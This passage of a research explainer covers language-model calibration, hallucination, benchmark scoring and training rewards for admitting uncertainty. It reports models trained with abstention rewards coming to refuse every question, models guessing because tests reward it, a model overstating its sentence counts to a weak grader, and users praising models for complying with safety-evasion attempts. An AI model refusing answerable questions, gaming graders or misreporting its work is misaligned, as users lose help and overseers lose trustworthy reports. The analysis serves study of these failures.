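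The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one measured word probabilities and the other measured statements, on different models. Later work makes it hard to blame either stage alone. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found significant overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 after direct preference optimization. *Know When You're Wrong* started with a small Qwen3 model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. Additional supervised fine-tuning restored its calibration, while more reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization on the same data did not.

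Supervised fine-tuning damaged calibration in the 2023 study and repaired it in the 2026 experiment, probably because the training data differed. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues trained repeatedly on a narrow set of general instructions. The 2026 experiment used the same kinds of task for training as for the test, and included training examples in which the model had to evaluate its own answers. Matching the frequencies in the training text helps calibration only if those frequencies resemble the ones in the test.

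### An answer in the assistant's message

The chat format adds a further distortion. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options as the answer, and asked how confident they were that it was correct. Each answer appeared once in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, and once in the user's message. The researchers tested every option, so three of the four answers to each question were wrong.

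They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". Across the six models, confidence was higher for the assistant's answer by 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 points respectively, and expected calibration error was higher by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points. For GPT-5.2, the confidence gaps were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

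With the seven phrases, the gap varied widely between models, from 46 points for the larger Qwen3 model to only 2.5 for the larger Llama. The researchers call the pattern "ownership bias" and contrast it with sycophancy, which would predict higher confidence in the user's answer. They suggest that the model treats having chosen an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This explanation is a guess, particularly since the researchers, not the model, had supplied the answer.

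They recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence figure, which requires no training. Part of the benefit may come from the design of the test. With three wrong answers out of four, almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's figures will improve its calibration. But the gap also appeared, though generally smaller, on mathematics problems and other questions without listed options.

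The remedy also leaves a lot of overconfidence. Exactly one option is correct, so the four figures for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their average total was 198% to 315% for the assistant's answers and still 135% to 243% for the user's.

### Two groups behind one figure

Developers can also correct confidence figures after training, using a formula fitted to questions with known answers. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's raw confidence was exactly 100% on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini's on 45.7%. After correction, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 4.8% on every test. But a formula that uses only the raw figure gives every answer at 100% the same corrected value, even though some of those answers may be much more reliable than others.

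Suppose a model gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, each with 80% confidence. Its answers are correct for 95% of the 500 famous people and 65% of the 500 private individuals.

| Group | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 500 | 475 | 95% | 80% | 15 points too low |
| Private individuals | 500 | 325 | 65% | 80% | 15 points too high |
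| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The ECE is zero because the extra right answers about famous people cancel out the extra wrong answers about private individuals. But a reader who relies on the 80% figure would expect 100 wrong dates among the private individuals, and there are 175.

The ECE of zero also depends on what users ask. If a company uses the model for background checks and 90% of its questions concern private individuals, overall accuracy drops to 68% and the ECE rises to 0.12, although the model hasn't changed. As Nakkiran and colleagues note, the definition of calibration depends crucially on the distribution of questions. An ECE measured on trivia questions doesn't carry over to other uses.

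Good average calibration may even make matters worse for the second group. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which presents a method for correcting confidence, warns that better calibration may increase users' trust in answers that are still wrong.

### Calibration for every group on a list

Multicalibration requires the confidence figures to be right within groups as well as overall. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three other computer scientists introduced it in 2018. The developer first draws up a list of groups, which may overlap. The requirement is then, for every group on the list and every confidence level p:

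|share of correct answers among the group's answers with confidence p − p| ≤ a small tolerance

A simple algorithm does this. It searches for a group and a confidence level where the gap exceeds the tolerance, shifts the confidence figures there by the size of the gap, and searches again. In the example, it would lower the figure for private individuals from 80% to 65% and raise the figure for famous people to 95%.

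The search always ends, because each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of answers affected times the square of the gap. Here each shift affects half the answers and closes a gap of 0.15, so it lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.0225. The two together take it from 0.16 to 0.1375. The score can't fall below zero, so the algorithm can't make large corrections forever. (With small groups it needs some extra care, so as not to chase chance variations.)

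Gianluca Detommaso and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024. Questions don't come with group labels, so they formed groups by clustering similar questions and by asking a model yes-or-no questions about each one. A label such as "concerns a private individual" could come from one of these yes-or-no questions.

This protects only the groups on the list. Suppose 250 of the private individuals have a personal web page and the model gets 90% of their birthdays right, but it gets 40% right for the 250 without one. The average is still 65%, so a model that states 65% confidence for all of them passes the test for private individuals. But its confidence is 25 points too low for people with a web page and 25 points too high for those without one.

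Adding "has a personal web page" to the list would reveal this, and the answers could then be divided further, but each division leaves fewer answers to learn from. With 500 answers, the measured accuracy on private individuals has a standard error of about 2 points. With 20 answers it is about 11 points, almost as large as the error the correction was meant to remove. With a single answer, the measured accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

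### Guarantees for factual claims

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns confidence scores into a guarantee, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted it to factual texts in 2024. In their version, a model splits an answer into single claims, as in the claim-by-claim checks described earlier. Each claim gets a confidence score, and a program deletes the claims that score below a cutoff set by conformal prediction.

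Suppose a developer has 99 model-written biographies in which people have checked every claim. For each biography, the developer records the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there is none. Deleting every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones. The developer sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold for future biographies.

If the next biography comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore at least 90%, and in that case everything left in the text is true. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the program would then have to delete far more true claims along with the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto report guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

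"True" here means that the claims passed the check used for the first 99 biographies, so an error in the reference source carries over. A text with every claim deleted also counts as a success. The 90% is an average over all biographies. If half are about famous people and half about private individuals, the method could succeed for 99% of the famous people and 81% of the private individuals, which averages to 90%. A reader of a private individual's biography would then have a 19% risk of seeing a false claim, nearly twice the stated 10%.

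A separate threshold for each group solves this particular problem. To offer a 90% guarantee without deleting every claim, the developer would need at least nine checked biographies of private individuals, and many more for a stable threshold. Biographies of private individuals would then probably lose more claims, because the method has to delete more where the model is less reliable. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a version in 2024 that can also handle overlapping groups and adjust the guaranteed level to the question.

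Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2021 that, without assumptions about how the data arise, a method for numerical prediction that guarantees 90% success for every possible case must give ranges too wide to be useful. For biographies, the comparable way to give every person a guarantee would be to delete nearly everything.

### Whether one probability can be wrong

A single outcome can refute a stated confidence only if that confidence was 0% or 100%. Suppose a model gives 15 June as Kalai's birthday with 80% confidence, and the date is wrong. The 80% may still be right, because one in five answers given at that confidence should be wrong. A correct date wouldn't have confirmed the 80% either.

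In *On Individual Risk* (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes two ways of understanding a probability for one case. The first starts with a group and applies its frequency to each member. The second starts with the individual and treats group frequencies as the result of many individual probabilities.

If we judge one answer by how often the model is right across a group, we have to choose the group. Kalai is a person, a computer scientist, and somebody whose birthday may be missing from the model's training data. The model's dates might be right for 80% of people, 70% of computer scientists and 0.3% of people whose birthdays are missing from the data. All three frequencies can be correct, and nothing about Kalai determines which one applies to him. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the group as far as possible doesn't solve it, because the narrowest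 group contains only this answer, and the frequency of correct answers in that group is zero.

Starting with the individual raises a different problem. On one view, a probability is a physical tendency, like that of a radioactive atom to decay within an hour. This may apply to tomorrow's rain, but Kalai's birthday was settled decades ago, so the physical probability of "15 June" is zero. On another view, a probability expresses someone's degree of belief given what they know. An 80% belief can then be unreasonable, or inconsistent with other beliefs, but there is no true probability to compare it with. Dawid compares several more interpretations and concludes that individual risk remains a "subtle and elusive" concept.

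Some calibrated confidence figures are better than others. The model that gave 80% for every birthday is calibrated over the 1,000 answers, and so is a second model that gives 95% for famous people and 65% for private individuals. Yet they disagree by 15 points on every answer. We can decide between them by checking the answers where the second model's figure is lower than the first's. Those are right 65% of the time, so the first model's 80% is wrong for that group.

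Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein generalized this argument in a paper first released in 2022. If two models disagree substantially on many cases, data from those cases will show that at least one of them is wrong and provide a way to improve it. Repeating the process brings the models' predictions closer together. Dawid had proved in 1985 that any two computable methods making an endless sequence of forecasts must eventually agree if both remain calibrated on every subsequence a computer program could select.

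Agreement between models still depends on the information available to them. Two models without information about who has a personal web page may both assign 65% confidence to their answers about every private individual, while a third with that information would assign 90% for some and 40% for others. A developer who reports 65% can defend it as the share of the model's answers about private individuals that were right on a particular set of test questions. That figure may justify checking the birthday the model gives for a particular person, but it can't show whether that date is wrong.

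## Rewards for admitting uncertainty

A model that is 65% confident about someone's birthday can give the date, give the date with that percentage, or say "I don't know". Which reply it learns to give depends on how training and tests score each one.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of getting a birthday right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a blind guess among 365 dates earns 0.003 points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the best expected score under this kind of grading, because whatever a test-taker believes about a question, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

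A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model is right with probability p, then:

expected score for answering = p − L × (1 − p)

Abstaining still earns 0, so answering pays only when this figure is above zero, which means:

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

| Penalty L | Answering pays above | Expected score at a 30% chance | Expected score at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
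| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The same threshold applies when a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0.

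### How well-known tests score "I don't know"

Penalties for wrong answers are common in human exams but rare in the tests that developers use to advertise their models. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests featured on four leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Only WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' messages out of 10, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an invented answer can score higher than an honest "I don't know".

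Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave a false answer to every question with a stated confidence of 0% would have a calibration error of zero.

The survey covers only the most prominent tests. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of others, and some reward "I don't know". In one, the model is asked who probably planted a bomb when the text gives no way of telling. But tests that reward this answer have less influence on which model looks best.

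Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect by testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They first asked the questions alone, then added a statement that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
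| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.1 points per wrong answer would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. When also told the scoring, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its earlier lower accuracy came from abstaining, not from knowing less.

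The same figures are evidence against the objection that such models refuse too often. With the scoring stated, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about 6 more right, so roughly nine in ten of the answers it had held back would have been wrong. Holding back such answers lowers the score in a pub quiz, where wrong answers carry no penalty, but seems worthwhile for most other purposes.

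### Stating the penalty in the question

When the penalty for errors is hidden, a model has to guess how large it is. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the prompt. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large, as students do in exams.

They tested the idea in February 2026 with four models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried to reduce hallucination with a simple consistency check. The model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". The table shows average scores per question with and without the check.

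| Model | Scoring hidden, no penalty | Scoring hidden, penalty of 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

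The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered accuracy, which is the score with no penalty, for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check. The error rate is the first column minus the second. For GPT-5, it fell from 44% to 14%, while accuracy fell by seven points.

The check raised every score when each error lost a point, even if the prompt didn't include the penalty. Including the penalty in the prompt also helped on its own, because the models adjusted to it. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude adjusted in the other direction when prompted to make its best guess, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

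In the third column, wrong answers carry no penalty, so the model has no reason to abstain. The researchers therefore replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The gains in that column show that a second attempt helps a little, but they are not evidence that the original check stopped reducing accuracy.

The models also adjusted too little. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had always answered "I don't know".

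Kalai and colleagues used default settings and didn't adjust for cost, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the models. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, which makes questions without a rubric more realistic. Their three categories of right, wrong and no answer leave out replies such as "I'd guess the 15th of June", which may serve a user better than an unqualified date or a refusal.

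### A benchmark that penalizes errors

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has published a benchmark that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. The benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, taken from academic and industry sources. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

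According to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score because it hallucinated less. Artificial Analysis measures hallucination as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

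Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable therefore gives more right answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Fable would score higher than Carbon only if the penalty per error were below about half a point.

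A low hallucination rate isn't enough for a high score, since a model could reduce its rate to zero by declining every question. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it isn't among the top three, so it can't have got much more than 48% of the questions right.

Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests do little good as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly met this objection by including AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its main index, as listed in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. According to Raschka, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the total in version 5.0 of the index, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%.

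These weights discourage blind guesses. Take a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines the rest. If it answers one more question in every hundred and is right, it gains 0.1 points on the index. If it is wrong, its hallucination rate rises from zero to one in 40, and it loses 0.125 points. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 56%.

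### Rewarding "I don't know" during training

Developers can also include the penalty in the reinforcement learning reward. The usual version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

When no reply in a group is correct, this reward can still train the model to abstain, which a reward for correctness alone cannot do. Suppose one of the eight wrong guesses at Kalai's birthday is replaced by "I don't know", which scores 0, while the other seven score −1 each. The average reward is then −0.875. The abstention is 0.875 above average and each wrong date is 0.125 below it, so training shifts the weights towards abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) compares this reward with one that gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. With that second reward, the model soon stopped abstaining almost entirely.

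The method can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains, so a model that never says "I don't know" may first have to learn to do so from example answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such examples can help a model abstain more often when it should, if developers use them carefully.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets the penalty by field. It suggests 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and about 99%.

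Rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty can teach it to refuse to answer anything. *KARL* (2026) describes this happening early in training with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The models abstained more and more, often until they declined every question. All the responses in a group then earned the same reward, so training could no longer correct the behavior.

Rewarding abstention can lead a model to give up on problems it could have learned to solve. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in 10% of its attempts, and practice would raise this to 80%. If attempts are grouped in eights, 43% of the groups will contain no right answer. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, training always favors the abstentions. Abstaining is reasonable for a model with a 10% chance of being right, but it also ends the practice that would have made the model better. This isn't a problem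 for questions like an unpublished birthday, which the model couldn't learn to answer through practice.

Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help in these groups. Many training programs divide the difference between each reply's reward and the group average by the spread of rewards within the group. With only two kinds of reply, this cancels out the size of the gap between their rewards, so an abstention worth slightly more than an error is reinforced as strongly as one worth much more.

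Collapse isn't inevitable, though. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* found that moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Larger models probably produce fewer groups with no right answer, and the size of the abstention reward does matter in groups that have one.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the reward for abstaining on each question, using agreement among the model's attempts to measure its confidence. They report no loss of accuracy compared with the starting model, and the best results on five of six categories in a benchmark of questions that a model should decline. But their method beat the fixed reward on only 17 of the 31 sets of questions.

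### Rewarding honest confidence

A model trained to abstain below 50% gives the user no way to tell a 51% answer from a 99% one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state a confidence figure with every answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence q:

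reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as:

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence earns an average reward of 0.09, stating 100% earns −0.4, and stating 0% earns 0. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the chance that the answer is right, p. That maximum is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

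Training still rewards guessing, because the expected reward, p², is never negative. With no information about a person's birthday, the best policy is to name a date and state a confidence of 0.3%. Users can then hide answers whose confidence is below a threshold they choose.

Some proper scoring rules would not work in place of the Brier score. One is the logarithmic score, which works like the cross-entropy loss in pretraining and has no upper limit on its penalty. With this score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would on average earn 0.3 for correctness and lose 0.61, for a total of −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn exactly 0, so the model would score higher by answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. A larger bonus for correctness would lower this threshold but never remove it. The Brier penalty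 can't exceed 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough.

Damani and colleagues warn that methods that reward only calibration have the same weakness, because an answer that is certain to be wrong gets a perfect score if its stated confidence is 0%.

The researchers tested RLCR on Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights. They trained one version on mathematics problems and another on 20,000 questions, each about a set of paragraphs. For two thirds of these questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE).

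| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | Paragraphs | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Paragraphs | Six other tests | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

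On familiar tasks, the calibration reward lowered accuracy by less than a point and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the paragraph questions. On new tasks, it roughly halved the calibration error compared with ordinary training, but the remaining errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are large. A model with an average error that large can assign 90% confidence to answers that are right 65% of the time.

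Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that the model writes before it states a figure. In tests on the paragraph questions, asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the text by more than half.

A separate model trained to judge the first model's answers did about as well on familiar tasks. On mathematics, it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But it did worse on new tasks, and it requires running two large models.

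*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026), a successor to this work, repeated the comparison with three small models trained on mathematics. RLCR lowered their mathematical accuracy by 2.0, 0.6 and 7.4 points compared with a reward for correctness alone. Damani and colleagues had found a drop of only 0.2 points, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on the model and the training set-up.

Lee and Lee also ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning. Training penalizes a gap between the two confidence figures when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This reduced the loss of accuracy to between 0.3 and 2.8 points. On new tasks, ECE was 0.16 to 0.19, down from 0.20 to 0.28 with RLCR.

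Part of that gain may simply come from lower confidence. With the added penalties, a model no longer earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right earns the most by stating 40%. That bias helps when models are overconfident, as these were on new tasks, but it would hurt a model that was already calibrated. The AUROC results fit this explanation. On new tasks, AUROC was the same as with RLCR for two of the models and rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for the third. For Qwen2.5 it was 0.54, so the model's confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

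*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that a model gives several answers at once, each with its own confidence. For a feverish patient coughing up blood, the model listed tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. A list like this is more useful to a doctor than a single diagnosis or "I don't know".

On a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the new training raised the average number of correct diagnoses among three from 0.65 to 0.77. The model also generated less than half as much text as the single-answer model did when asked three times. But the first diagnosis on its list was right in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for a single answer from the older method, so a user who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off.

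### Reporting mistakes after the answer

The methods described so far reward the answer and the admission of doubt together, so training can improve one while making the other worse. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward them separately. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it receives a further instruction to write a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties.

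During training, a separate reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. If the model admits that it broke an instruction, the admission therefore does not lower its reward for the answer and can raise its reward for the report.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong, and a careless grader might have accepted them. In its confession, the model reported that the letter didn't meet the requirement.

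Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to report it. Taken literally, this is a share of all answers, including those in which the model broke no instruction. If the model broke instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to report 22% of those violations.

In a second, more informative experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The weak grader scored the answers higher as training went on, while a stronger grader found them less accurate. The confessions still became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all of its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that convinces the grader. That may not always hold, because Wen and colleagues showed that training can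 make false arguments more convincing. OpenAI also describes its experiments as small and a proof of concept.

For hallucinations, the main limit is what the model can detect. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed failures came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't recognized. A false birthday is often an unrecognized mistake. If nothing in the weights distinguishes the wrong date from the right one, an honest report can't identify the error, though it can list the date as uncertain. Even then, the report doesn't change the answer, so the user sees only the false date unless the developer shows the report or acts on it.

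### Penalties and real harm

All these rewards depend on a judgment of how bad an error is. As Kalai and colleagues note, OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify the size of either gap. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes the two gaps equal, which is convenient for a benchmark but has no particular connection with harm.

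The harm from a false answer varies even within one subject. Kalai and colleagues compare an invented acronym with a false weight limit for an elevator, and add that overstating the weight limit is worse than making a small mistake in a study aid. Overstating the limit is also worse than understating it, but a single penalty applies equally to both errors. A false birthday may spoil a greeting card or cause a background check to confuse two people, and the question can look identical in both cases.

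Silence can do harm too. The formula at the start of this section gives abstaining a score of 0, as if it cost the user nothing. If it costs c points, answering pays when:

p > (L − c) ÷ (1 + L)

Suppose a model gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses 9 for a wrong one, and scores 0 for not answering. It should then answer only when it is more than 90% confident. If a person with chest pain needs to know whether to call an ambulance, and not answering loses 4 points, the threshold falls to 50%. A model trained with the 90% threshold would withhold advice that this person should have whenever its confidence was between 50% and 90%.

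If a model states its confidence, each user can apply a threshold that fits the situation, which avoids some of this. But strict thresholds require very accurate confidence figures. *Honesty over Accuracy* uses a penalty of 100 for wrong answers in medical diagnosis, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above 99%. To show with reasonable certainty that a model's "99%" answers are wrong no more than 1% of the time, a developer would need about 300 such answers with no errors, from the kind of patients the model will be used for.

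## Feedback from users after release

Once a model is in use, some of its answers reach people who can tell when they are wrong. Kalai could spot a mistake about his own birthday that hardly any paid rater would catch. Similarly, a patient knows which pills she takes, and a programmer can run the suggested code. Developers could use these people's reactions to correct errors that every earlier signal missed, depending on which reactions they receive and how they use them.

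### The path of one correction

OpenAI may train on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts, including corrections such as "That is wrong, my birthday is in autumn", unless the user opts out or uses Temporary Chat, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has similar rules for personal accounts and exempts incognito chats, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Before September 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary chats only if users switched this on. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that it may now do so unless they switch it off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October of that year to choose, and applied the change only to new or resumed chats.

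With business accounts, by contrast, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations unless the organization opts in. On OpenAI's developer platform, members of an organization see a thumbs-down button for sharing feedback only after the account's owner enables it.

On a personal account, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override an opt-out from training. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores it for up to five years and may also train on it. So if Kalai has opted out, a correction he types stays out of training unless he also clicks thumbs-down, which makes the whole chat available for training.

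Before anyone at Anthropic reviews a chat for training, the company separates it from the user's ID, such as an email address. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, only a small number of people involved in training have access, and software filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI also takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data and, according to its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, trains its models not to answer requests for private information about individuals.

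These safeguards protect Kalai's privacy, but they probably make his correction less useful. A reviewer who reads "my birthday" without a name can't check whether the writer is Kalai. A filter for personal details may also delete the date.

If the conversation is kept, it joins a very large pool of conversations. A thumbs-down can become part of a reward signal, but the correction itself, "autumn", will probably play no part in training unless somebody turns it into an example answer.

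Neither company gives users a date by which a correction will take effect, or promises that it will. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year from May 2024, which gives some idea of the pace. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out later doesn't remove a user's data from models that the company has already trained, or from training that has already started.

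### Different kinds of reaction

Users react in several ways, and each tells the developer something different:

| Reaction | Example | What the developer can learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Kalai clicks thumbs-down on "15 June" | Somebody disliked the answer | The click gives no reason |
| Written correction | "My birthday is in autumn" | What is wrong, and sometimes what is right | The user may be mistaken |
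| Edit | A user replaces "15 June" in a draft speech | The user's exact replacement | Many edits are a matter of taste |
| Repeated question | "When exactly was Kalai born?" | The first answer didn't satisfy the user | The first question may have been unclear |
| Later outcome | A user moves a birthday reminder from June to October | What happened when somebody relied on the answer | It arrives late and may have another cause |

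Users often give feedback in their messages to a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations: WildChat, from a chatbot that was free in exchange for users' logs, and LMSYS, from Chatbot Arena. The researchers labeled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations. The second user message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. From the fifth on, nearly every user message contained feedback, though praise was rare.

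But much of this feedback expresses a preference rather than correcting an error. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a label on the y-axis of a plot. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split real feedback into separate points. About 19% of the points concerned something that any fully valid answer needed, such as a factual correction or a length limit the user had set. Another 43% were optional refinements, such as an analogy from the kitchen. The remaining 38% gave no reliable direction, often because the user had moved on to a different request.

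### Why complaints are a weak measure of accuracy

In an invented example, a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong. Users notice 100 of the errors and click thumbs-down on 5 of them. They also click thumbs-down on 90 of the 9,000 right answers because of tone or length.

Only 5 of the 95 complaints concern an error. Users complain about 1% of right answers but only 0.5% of wrong ones, so training the model to avoid complaints would, if anything, slightly favor errors.

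The total number of complaints is an equally misleading way to test a new version. If an update halves the number of errors and changes nothing else, complaints rise from 95 to about 98, because users now get more correct answers that they may find too long. If another update doubles the errors to 2,000 but improves the tone enough to halve the other complaints, the total falls to 50, and the update looks much better than the first even though it is much worse.

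If users instead noticed every error, as they might with code that crashes, the same 5% click rate would produce 50 complaints about the 1,000 wrong answers. A wrong answer would then be five times as likely as a right one to draw a complaint, so the feedback would favor accuracy.

Praise is also flawed feedback. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In examples they read, users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In the LMSYS dataset, many prompts followed by praise were attempts to get around the model's safety training.

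### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

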